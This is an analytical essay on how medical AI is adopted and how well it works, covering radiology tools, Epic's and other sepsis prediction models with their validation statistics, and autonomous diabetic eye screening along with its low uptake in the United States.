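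The number of radiologists alone would prove little, because it is limited by the number of training posts and training takes many years. One doctor who wrote an essay in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and was still a second-year resident when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. Pay and vacancies respond faster to changes in demand. Hospitals are raising pay and waiting four months to fill a post, which they would not be doing if AI had made many radiologists unnecessary.

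Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their job was at obvious risk but is thriving, which makes him more confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs. How reassuring this is depends on why radiologists are still needed.

### Five explanations

One explanation is that the tools are narrow. A typical model answers a single question about a single kind of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules, so a radiologist would need dozens of models to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. This explains the 2010s well, but it is a limit on what the tools can do, so it gives little support to the idea that society adopts good technology slowly. The tools are also becoming less narrow. Stanford HAI lists two products, authorised in 2025 and 2026, that appear from their names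 to triage several conditions in one scan, though triage is still far less than a full report. Seth says that a complex scan requires a judgement on dozens of organ systems together, and that broader models which combine images and text have significant gaps. One cause is a lack of data. Stanford HAI estimates that training sets for medical images are about 100 times smaller than those for ordinary images.

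Autonomous AI also faces a higher bar than assistive AI. Makers of assistive tools have to match what is already on sale, and makers of autonomous ones must also show that their tool will refuse any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual machine. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. These rules prevent replacement but do little to stop radiologists from using AI. It is harder to say how much delay they cause, because a rule only holds back a tool that would otherwise be good enough, and for most kinds of scan nobody has shown that such a tool exists. Works in Progress says that every retrained model needs new approval, but this is partly out of date, since about 10% of the devices cleared in 2025 came with a pre-agreed plan that lets the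 maker update them.

Malpractice insurers add a further obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program can repeat one error across thousands of patients. Many policies now cover only reads that a physician has reviewed, and one standard clause reads "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Under such terms, a hospital that let software sign reports would bear the losses itself. But a manufacturer can cover those losses instead. The maker of the best-known autonomous device, which screens eyes for damage from diabetes, insures its own product and compensates clinics for its errors. The maker of a chest X-ray reader could do the same if it trusted its software enough, so the exclusions probably reflect doubts about the software as well as slow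 institutions.

Many commentators rely on a fourth point, that radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of Works in Progress objected to this figure in a comment because the other 64% includes teaching and hands-on procedures, which many radiologists do not do, as well as meals and personal time. Talking to colleagues took up only 17.8%. The commenter expects radiologists who mainly read scans to spend most of their working day doing so. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the software company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which leaves little time for anything else.

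Radiologists' other work would protect all their jobs only if demand for scans grew a great deal. Even if the 36% figure for reading time is right, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100 if AI did all the reading and nothing else changed. Keeping all 100 busy would require 56% more scans, assuming the other work grew in proportion. If reading takes 60% of their time, 40 radiologists would be enough, and keeping all 100 busy would require 150% more scans.

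Demand has grown that much before. In the early 2000s, American hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital in Canada, the same change raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Yet no radiologists lost their jobs, according to Works in Progress. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report had fallen from 76 hours to 38, so doctors ordered scans that had once been too slow to be useful. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises.

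It is less clear that AI has had this effect. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but the population was also ageing and more people had insurance. Few radiologists used AI for much of that period, so AI can't have caused most of the growth. Also, after the switch from film to digital images, a person still had to read every extra scan, whereas if software reads scans alone, extra scans add only to radiologists' other tasks.

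The rules on autonomy and payment therefore matter more than the explanations based on workload suggest. As long as a physician must read every scan, growing demand means more work for radiologists. Radiologists, Gans's canary, are thus a less reassuring sign for workers whose customers may legally buy the AI's output without them.

### How radiologists use an AI's opinion

The current arrangement assumes that a radiologist with AI does better than either alone. Langlotz gives a good argument for this in Knowable Magazine, using a hypothetical AI that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the AI misses, because the two make different mistakes.

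In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI predictions help radiologists read X-rays. They recruited 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's probabilities for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The clinical history improved the radiologists' judgments, but the AI's predictions did not improve them on average.

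The radiologists used the AI's advice, which helped them when the AI was confident and made them do worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%. The AI's estimate is also 60%. If the two estimates were independent, the chance would now be 69%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, so it adds much less than that. Giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its help, but counting the same evidence twice can make the radiologist do worse than with no AI.

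Agarwal and colleagues calculate from these results that the best system would send most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. They add that this would change if radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, which a short experiment can't rule out.

Evidence from a working hospital system suggests that radiologists' habits do change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after the hospitals installed an AI that flags likely clots and moves those scans up the queue. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when to trust it, or stopped checking. Patients' death rates stayed about the same,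 so there is no sign of harm or of a large benefit.

The study also reports that the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the total number of scans rose by only 16%. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading such scans in a given month, so the increase may reflect hospitals giving the work to fewer radiologists rather than a large gain in productivity. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's job. The average time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis did not change.

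### Katz's claim

If AI adds little by assisting radiologists, a hospital has more reason to let it read some scans alone. Mitchell Katz, a physician who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he was prepared to do so. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel, if the hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He was referring to first reads of mammograms and X-rays, and had the rising cost of radiologists in mind, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* and *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. Katz was saying that AI could already do the work Hinton had forecast it would do, and that only regulation prevented hospitals from using it that way.

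Radiologists called the idea "dangerous" and "naive". Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, described it as unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* report from a professional meeting that April. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's own hospitals, asked their employer to "value healers over algorithms".

Seth gives the fullest reply. He argues that finding an abnormality is different from judging what it means for a particular patient, and that removing the radiologist leaves nobody clearly responsible for a mistake. He also says that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little. This cost argument is weaker than it looks, because a hospital that waits four months to fill a post is short of staff as well as money. Seth accepts that AI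 will very likely be able to read scans alone at some point.

Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Katz pays radiologists, the union represents doctors, and Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists. The published evidence does not fully support Katz's claim. The MASAI trial of mammography AI did not test reading without a radiologist. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment on chest X-rays, the AI did better than most of the participants, but the experiment used old images and judged accuracy against a panel's opinion. To test Katz's claim, a hospital would need permission to let AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist, and researchers would have to follow the patients to see what the AI missed.

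## Hospital software that predicts sepsis

Sepsis is an overwhelming immune reaction to infection, and it can damage organs and kill. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, according to Cleveland Clinic (2025), and it is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Antibiotics work well if doctors start them early, but symptoms vary so much between patients that doctors can easily miss the onset. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives a 4% increase in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells sepsis software, gives up to 7.6%. Both figures come from comparing patients treated sooner with patients treated later, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the increase.

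Hospitals already store each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results electronically. A program can scan these records all day and alert a nurse when they suggest early sepsis. The alert is useful only if it arrives before the doctors recognize the sepsis themselves, and if the nurse hasn't seen so many false alerts that they ignore this one.

According to Bayesian Health, the FDA has historically not overseen programs that monitor patients continuously for sepsis, unlike software that reads X-rays. Hospitals could therefore switch on the sepsis programs without FDA review, and many did.

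### Epic's first model

Epic Systems makes one of the most widely used electronic record systems in the United States. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical formula that gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above guessing. With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or two thirds, and produced alerts for 18% of all stays.

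| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, and specificity was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays. Putting these into the formula for positive predictive value gives the share of alerts that were right:

(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

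The alerts were false 88% of the time. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%. The model's negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 95%, only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who did not have sepsis.

Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis with the same specificity, 71% of its alerts would still have been false.

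Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because only 183 of the 843 patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 patients for every one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Nurses who rechecked a patient each time the score passed 6 would have needed 109 checks to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

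Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to whether and when a patient had sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists among the likely causes of its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate on old records without giving the doctor any new information.

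The software has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies, one covering nine hospitals, and reports an overall AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

### Fast adoption of a poor tool

Epic's software spread quickly, with hundreds of American hospitals installing it within about three years of its release, although Narayanan and Kapoor use its failure to illustrate why AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work. It failed because the model predicted sepsis less accurately in hospitals than Epic's figures suggested. Patients could therefore benefit little from it, however well a hospital organised its wards around the alerts.

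Their point still holds, but less strongly. The model only assisted clinicians, so its spread doesn't show that hospitals will quickly let AI make decisions. Its failure may also have made some hospitals more careful about the next tool.

Several things made adoption easy. The model came from the company that already ran the hospital's records, so the hospital didn't need a new supplier. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, which gave hospitals a reason to install a screening tool. The model could also be used without anyone having to show a regulator that it worked.

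Epic's model reached hospitals in the usual way, through the supplier of their record system. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their record-system supplier. Only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. On these figures, about a quarter of all American hospitals were using predictive models that they had not checked for accuracy on their own patients.

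A local check would have helped, because the Michigan researchers found the problem using records that any hospital with the model would have had. But a small hospital may have no staff who know how to do such a check. The normal-technology account predicts caution in risky work, but many hospitals adopted an inadequate tool without checking it.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and Epic adjusts it to each hospital using that hospital's past records.

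Wong, Currey and colleagues (Wong was also first author of the 2021 study) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The test was prospective, using scores the model produced for current patients after each system had switched it on. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
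|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new model is clearly better than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new model also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors had ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). The old model had mostly failed this stricter test. When the new model was right, its typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors' first sign of suspicion.

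Even so, at least 74% of the alerts were false at every site. MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that treats many poor patients, had the best AUROC of the four, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. For half of MetroHealth's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert would have to fall from 4% to about 1.1%. At Michigan, the old model caught 33% of sepsis cases in 2021 with a specificity of 83%. The new model catches 60% with the same specificity, but the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 12% to 13%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and it was rarer under the newer definition, after exclusions.

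Those exclusions make the model look somewhat better. Epic advises against relying on a score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. With them included, the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases rather than 60%. Doctors may recognise sepsis in many of these patients without the model, since they arrive already ill.

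The test is also somewhat circular, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look right. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the distortion is probably small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

### TREWS and a misplaced result

Researchers have reported fewer deaths with two other systems. A team at Johns Hopkins University developed one of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Bayesian Health now sells. In 2022 the team published results from five hospitals, covering 764,707 patient visits, 17,538 of them with sepsis. TREWS flagged 82% of the sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed about one alert in three. That rate is better than at any of the four sites with Epic's second version, although Wong, Currey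 and colleagues used a different standard from clinician confirmation.

The figure people remember, an 18.7% relative reduction in sepsis deaths, comes from comparing patients whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert got no prompt answer. TREWS monitored all of these patients, so the figure does not compare hospitals that had the system with hospitals that lacked it. Bayesian Health's announcement is accurate on this point, since it says patients are less likely to die when clinicians act on the alerts in time.

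That comparison supports the claim that fast treatment saves lives, but it is a poor measure of what a hospital gains by installing the software. A doctor who answers an alert within the hour may work on a better-staffed ward, or have a patient whose sepsis is unusually easy to recognise and treat. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

Some later sources credit this result to the wrong hospitals. Stanford HAI's 2026 index describes TREWS's installation at 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals and then lists the 18.7% reduction, the 82% detection rate and an 89% adoption rate among clinicians as outcomes of that deployment. But Cleveland Clinic's own announcement dates the same figures, slightly rounded, to July 2022, before the clinic worked with the company. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, also links an 18% fall in deaths to use "across dozens of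 U.S. hospitals". A reader who saw all of these might count three successes, but there was only one study.

Cleveland Clinic piloted TREWS at Fairview Hospital, where staff used it on more than 3,330 patients. The clinic reported that TREWS produced a tenth as many false alerts as the older rule-based tools, identified 46% more sepsis cases and flagged seven times as many patients before they had received antibiotics. These are large improvements, but the older tools were weak, and Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health. The announcement gives no death rates for the pilot.

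### COMPOSER

The other system is COMPOSER, the deep-learning model at the University of California San Diego with a reported 17% fall in sepsis deaths. Unlike Epic's models, it makes no prediction when a patient's data look too different from the cases it was trained on. It marks these patients as indeterminate, which cut false alarms by 75% in earlier tests. Alerts go to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, and in more than half of cases, the nurse replied that a doctor would be told immediately.

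*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the hospitals switched on COMPOSER with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. That amounts to about nine fewer deaths among the later patients, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

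Boussina and colleagues measured the published fall of 1.9 points against a statistical model of what would have happened without COMPOSER, allowing for the season and for how ill the patients were. The model predicted that 11.4% would die, with plausible values from 9.8% to 13.0%. More than half of the claimed benefit is therefore a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. The prediction is reasonable, because the later period ran from December to April, when winter infections are common. But the 17% figure depends on the model being right.

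Extra diagnoses of mild cases could also have lowered the death rate. The hospitals recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day after it, or roughly 110 extra patients over the 145 days. If all of these were mild cases that would have recovered undiagnosed, the later death rate without them would be 10.5%, slightly higher than before. But winter may explain the extra patients instead, and the average severity of illness was the same in both periods, so extra diagnoses probably don't explain the whole drop in the death rate.

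There is some evidence that COMPOSER improved care. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments and tests rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, and patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse had promised to notify a doctor. But the drop in deaths was statistically clear at only one of the two emergency departments, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden new programme can temporarily make everyone more attentive to sepsis.

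### Randomised trials

Most randomised trials of sepsis alerts are small or measured something other than survival. Boussina and colleagues describe one with 142 intensive-care patients in which an early machine-learning system reduced deaths and shortened stays, but a few more or fewer deaths would change a result from so small a trial. They also mention a small randomised test of Epic's own score at a single hospital, where patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. So the model that did badly in Michigan may have helped patients elsewhere. A weak alert can still help if it prompts someone to check on a patient sooner and the hospital has enough staff to respond.

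*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies in emergency care, found only three that examined effects on patients or their treatment rather than accuracy alone. One was a trial at a hospital in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. The review reports significant benefits to patients in two of the three studies. Those two appear to be the studies of COMPOSER and TREWS. If so, the Thai trial, the only randomised study of the three, showed faster treatment but no clear gain in health.

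A much larger trial, called SCREEN, tested electronic sepsis screening in about 60,000 ward patients. The result favoured screening after adjustment for the period in which patients were treated, although Critical Care Reviews gives the raw death rates as 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without. The adjustment was needed because the wards started screening one after another in a random order, so the screened patients came disproportionately from later months, and the COVID-19 pandemic arrived partway through. The trial is the best reason to think that early warning can save lives, though its screening used a simple bedside score rather than a learned model.

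None of these trials tested TREWS, COMPOSER or Epic's second version. A trial registered in Taiwan, ISRCTN's *Sepsis diagnosis transformed*, will compare clinicians using an AI system with clinicians following standard practice.

### Slow replacement

By August 2025, 95 health organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using Epic's second version, according to the company. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, although Epic had offered the better model for almost three years and four years had passed since the Michigan study. This delay is better evidence of institutional inertia than the original failure, though it concerns the removal of a bad tool more than the adoption of a good one. Hospitals may have been slow to switch partly because the second version has to be trained on local records before it can run, while the first worked with fixed settings.

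TREWS has spread less far than either. It had reached 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals by September 2025 and dozens of hospitals nationally by 2026, four years after its results appeared. A hospital that wants it must buy it from a second company and connect it to its record system. As with computer aids for mammography, ease of purchase seems to have mattered more than evidence. Even so, TREWS is a doubtful example of a proven tool going unused, because nobody has yet shown how many lives a hospital saves by installing it.

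The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's software in May 2026, the first clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis. The company said at the time that it expected Medicare to approve an add-on payment from October for cases where hospitals used the software. Such a payment might well speed up adoption, as it did for CAD. It would again come before a randomised trial had shown that the product benefits patients.

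## Eye screening without a doctor

The programs for mammograms, X-rays and sepsis mostly leave decisions to a clinician, partly because regulators and payers require it. But in April 2018, the FDA allowed one program to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor checking the result. Medicare pays for its use, and its maker accepts liability for its mistakes. Yet in 2023, American clinics appear to have used it or its rivals on fewer than one in a thousand people with diabetes, which suggests that rules are not the main thing holding back autonomous AI.

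Diabetic retinopathy is a disease in which high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than a quarter of Americans with diabetes have it, according to the American College of Physicians' *More than a quarter of diabetes patients have diabetic retinopathy, study estimates* (2023). It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, but timely treatment can cut the risk of blindness by over 90%. The early stages usually cause no symptoms, so patients need to be screened before they notice anything wrong.

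About 40 million Americans need a yearly eye exam because they have diabetes, and more than half miss it, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Nagy, Westlund and colleagues, who are studying how Americans get screened, cite other attendance estimates ranging from 15% to 77%. Even at 77%, about nine million people a year would go unscreened.

### Four photographs and a result

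The program, made by Digital Diagnostics, was called IDx-DR and is now called LumineticsCore. It works in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each retina with a special camera, and one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are sharp and well lit and show the right area. If they aren't good enough, the operator retakes them, and after repeated failures the program recommends drops to widen the pupils.

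A second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result. The result arrives within 30 seconds, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore®*. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the others should have another test in a year. If the photographs are still too poor to analyze, the program gives no diagnosis and the patient goes to a specialist.

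The FDA cleared the system only for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It does not screen for other eye diseases that a specialist might notice, such as glaucoma.

The clearance rested partly on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Existing clinic staff ran the program after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients' eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without the program. The program's results could be compared with the centre's grades for 819 patients.

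| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Program referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Program cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87% and specificity was 90%, or 91% after correcting for the extra high-risk patients the researchers had recruited. About 73% of the referrals were correct, far more than for Epic's sepsis alerts, mainly because retinopathy is much more common among diabetics than sepsis is among hospital patients. The program missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

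An almost identical version had scored a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute this validity gap of about ten points partly to better reference images and to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff. But the trial measured the gap before the product went on sale, which did not happen with Epic's first sepsis model. The maker's own researchers helped write the paper, so the maker was not a neutral party.

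### Payment and liability

A dedicated billing code took effect in January 2021, almost three years after clearance. By then the American Diabetes Association had endorsed autonomous AI for the exam, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. AI exams also began to count towards health insurers' quality scores, which gives insurers a reason to want them done.

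Medicare's national rate for the program's reading was $45.36 at first and is $46.76 in 2026. A doctor who reads the photographs remotely earns $30.39, according to Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates*, so Medicare pays about 50% more for the program. Private insurers pay more, with a median negotiated rate of $127.81 in a study cited by Harvard Public Health.

Digital Diagnostics promises to cover clinics for the program's errors, which malpractice insurers often exclude. According to Works in Progress, the promise applies only if the clinic followed the FDA label, which requires an adult patient, good photographs and no earlier retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls the arrangement exceptional.

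### How many people get the exam

The billing code covers only AI exams of the retina, so insurance claims give a rough count of them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) published the first national count in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*. They found 15,097 claims between January 2021 and June 2023 in a database that they estimated held about 40% of American claims. That scales to about 38,000 exams nationwide in 29 months, or 16,000 a year. If 40 million people need an exam each year, AI supplied about 0.04% of the exams needed.

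Hospital records show a similar result. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports on a search of records from 62 American health organisations, which found that only 3,440 of nearly five million diabetic patients had received an AI exam. That is 0.07% (the article gives 0.09%). Use barely changed, from 58.0 per 100,000 diabetic patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

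Two later studies of insurance claims are consistent with low use. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted every billed use of AI software among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Three-quarters of the 14,133 uses were heart scans, so at most about 3,600 were eye exams. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* found that the eye exam was one of the five most used AI services among Medicare patients, but that it had reached fewer than 40,000 people by the end of 2023.

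Wu and colleagues call the growth in AI eye exams exponential, but they were counting from zero in the first years of a new billing code, and the hospital records show almost no growth. More than 80% of the patients in those records who had AI exams lived in the South, so a few health systems may have done most of the exams.

All these counts could be too low. Clinics may perform exams without billing for them, and the hospital records clearly omit much eye care, since they show eye imaging for only 4.2% of diabetic patients in five years. The counts also end in 2023, so they exclude any recent surge. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the program. If each examined 700 patients a year, about what some sites have managed, the total would be 700,000, still less than 2% of the people who need an exam.

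### Randomised trials

A clinic that does install the program can expect to screen more people. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 diabetics aged 8 to 21 to get either an AI exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor and some teaching about why the exam matters. All 81 patients in the AI group had the exam. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) had an eye exam within six months.

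Perfect attendance in the AI group is less remarkable because the patients were already in the building. Photographing their eyes there and sending the images to a human reader might have screened just as many patients, but the trial did not test that option.

Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the patients who needed to see an eye doctor after the AI exam did so, compared with 22% in the other group. The two percentages measure different things. The 64% is 16 of the 25 patients the program had flagged, while the 22% is the same 18 visits as before, as a share of the whole other group, none of whom had a result yet.

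It is more useful to compare how many cases each approach found. A retina specialist reviewed the AI group's photographs and put the program's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and 15 were false alarms. Because the groups were randomized, roughly 10 patients in the other group probably had it too, but none of the 18 who saw an eye doctor did. The program therefore found disease that referral missed, but it also led to many unnecessary referrals. These patients were all younger than the label allows, and retinopathy is rarer at their age, so false alarms make up a larger share of positive results.

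A trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to go to a referral appointment if they get their screening result immediately. Researchers used AI to screen 827 patients and randomly assigned the 275 who needed referral to hear at once or to wait for a human to grade their photographs. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of those told at once went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant, but a remote human reader would find it hard to match the AI's speed.

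None of these results is about eyesight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on AI eye screening comes from accuracy studies rather than trials that measured patients' outcomes. Treatment works, so finding more cases early should save some people's sight if they get treated, but how many is unknown.

### Cameras, photographs and appointments

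The program replaces the person who interprets the photographs, but a clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time for the exam during a visit. Makers generally also charge subscription or licence fees. At Stanford, the health system's security and IT checks took about a year, according to KFF Health News, and staff then had to learn to take photographs that the AI could read.

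Clinics spread these fixed costs over few patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* reports that one institution screened 1,052 people in 18 months, or about 700 a year. At Medicare's 2026 rate, 700 exams bring in about $33,000, which has to cover the camera, the software and the staff. Medicare paid $7 each time a clinic used CAD, but the clinic already had the X-ray machine and was already taking the pictures. A large clinic could therefore earn more from CAD with much less extra work, so the eye exam's higher fee may be a weaker incentive.

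Poor photographs were a problem early on. In 2016, a Google program detected retinopathy in stored images with a sensitivity above 96%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), by Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, describes nurses in Thailand later using Google's system with their own patients. The system rejected about a fifth of the images, often because the rooms were too bright, and slow internet connections delayed results. Patients with rejected images might have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy.

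Getting readable photographs is still a problem in some places. In the American trial of IDx-DR, 24% of patients needed eye drops before the program could give a result, and 4% never got one. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 study from a German hospital, found lower accuracy once it counted patients with missing or unreadable photographs. But *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a programme that screened 93.6% of patients successfully and needed drops for fewer than 2%. Better cameras and software might solve much of this problem.

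They would help less with follow-up. The programme that Atta describes referred 27.2% of its patients to ophthalmology, and each then needed a specialist appointment. Even with an immediate result, about a third of the flagged patients in the American youth trial and half of those in Rwanda did not attend one within the study period. Specialists may have little reason to resist because, as Fooken and colleagues point out, the tool displaces little of their paid work if it mainly reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened.

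### England's human readers

No country has a well-documented record of adopting autonomous eye AI quickly. England achieved very high screening rates mostly without AI. Its national programme began in 2003 and invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over for regular eye photographs, which trained people grade. In 2018 it screened 2.23 million people, or 82.7% of those eligible, according to *Save our Sight (SOS)*. By 2010, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in England. Better diabetes treatment may have contributed, but this change is stronger evidence of a benefit to eyesight than anything yet published about AI screening.

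England's success suggests that a shortage of people to read the photographs is not the main reason Americans go unscreened. England's programme has a list of patients, invites them to screening and provides the cameras, whereas an American clinic that buys LumineticsCore gets only the reading. The hospital records Hutton describes also suggest this. In those records, remote reading by people grew by 185% between 2021 and 2023 while AI reading stayed flat, so some clinics were willing to install cameras but chose human readers.

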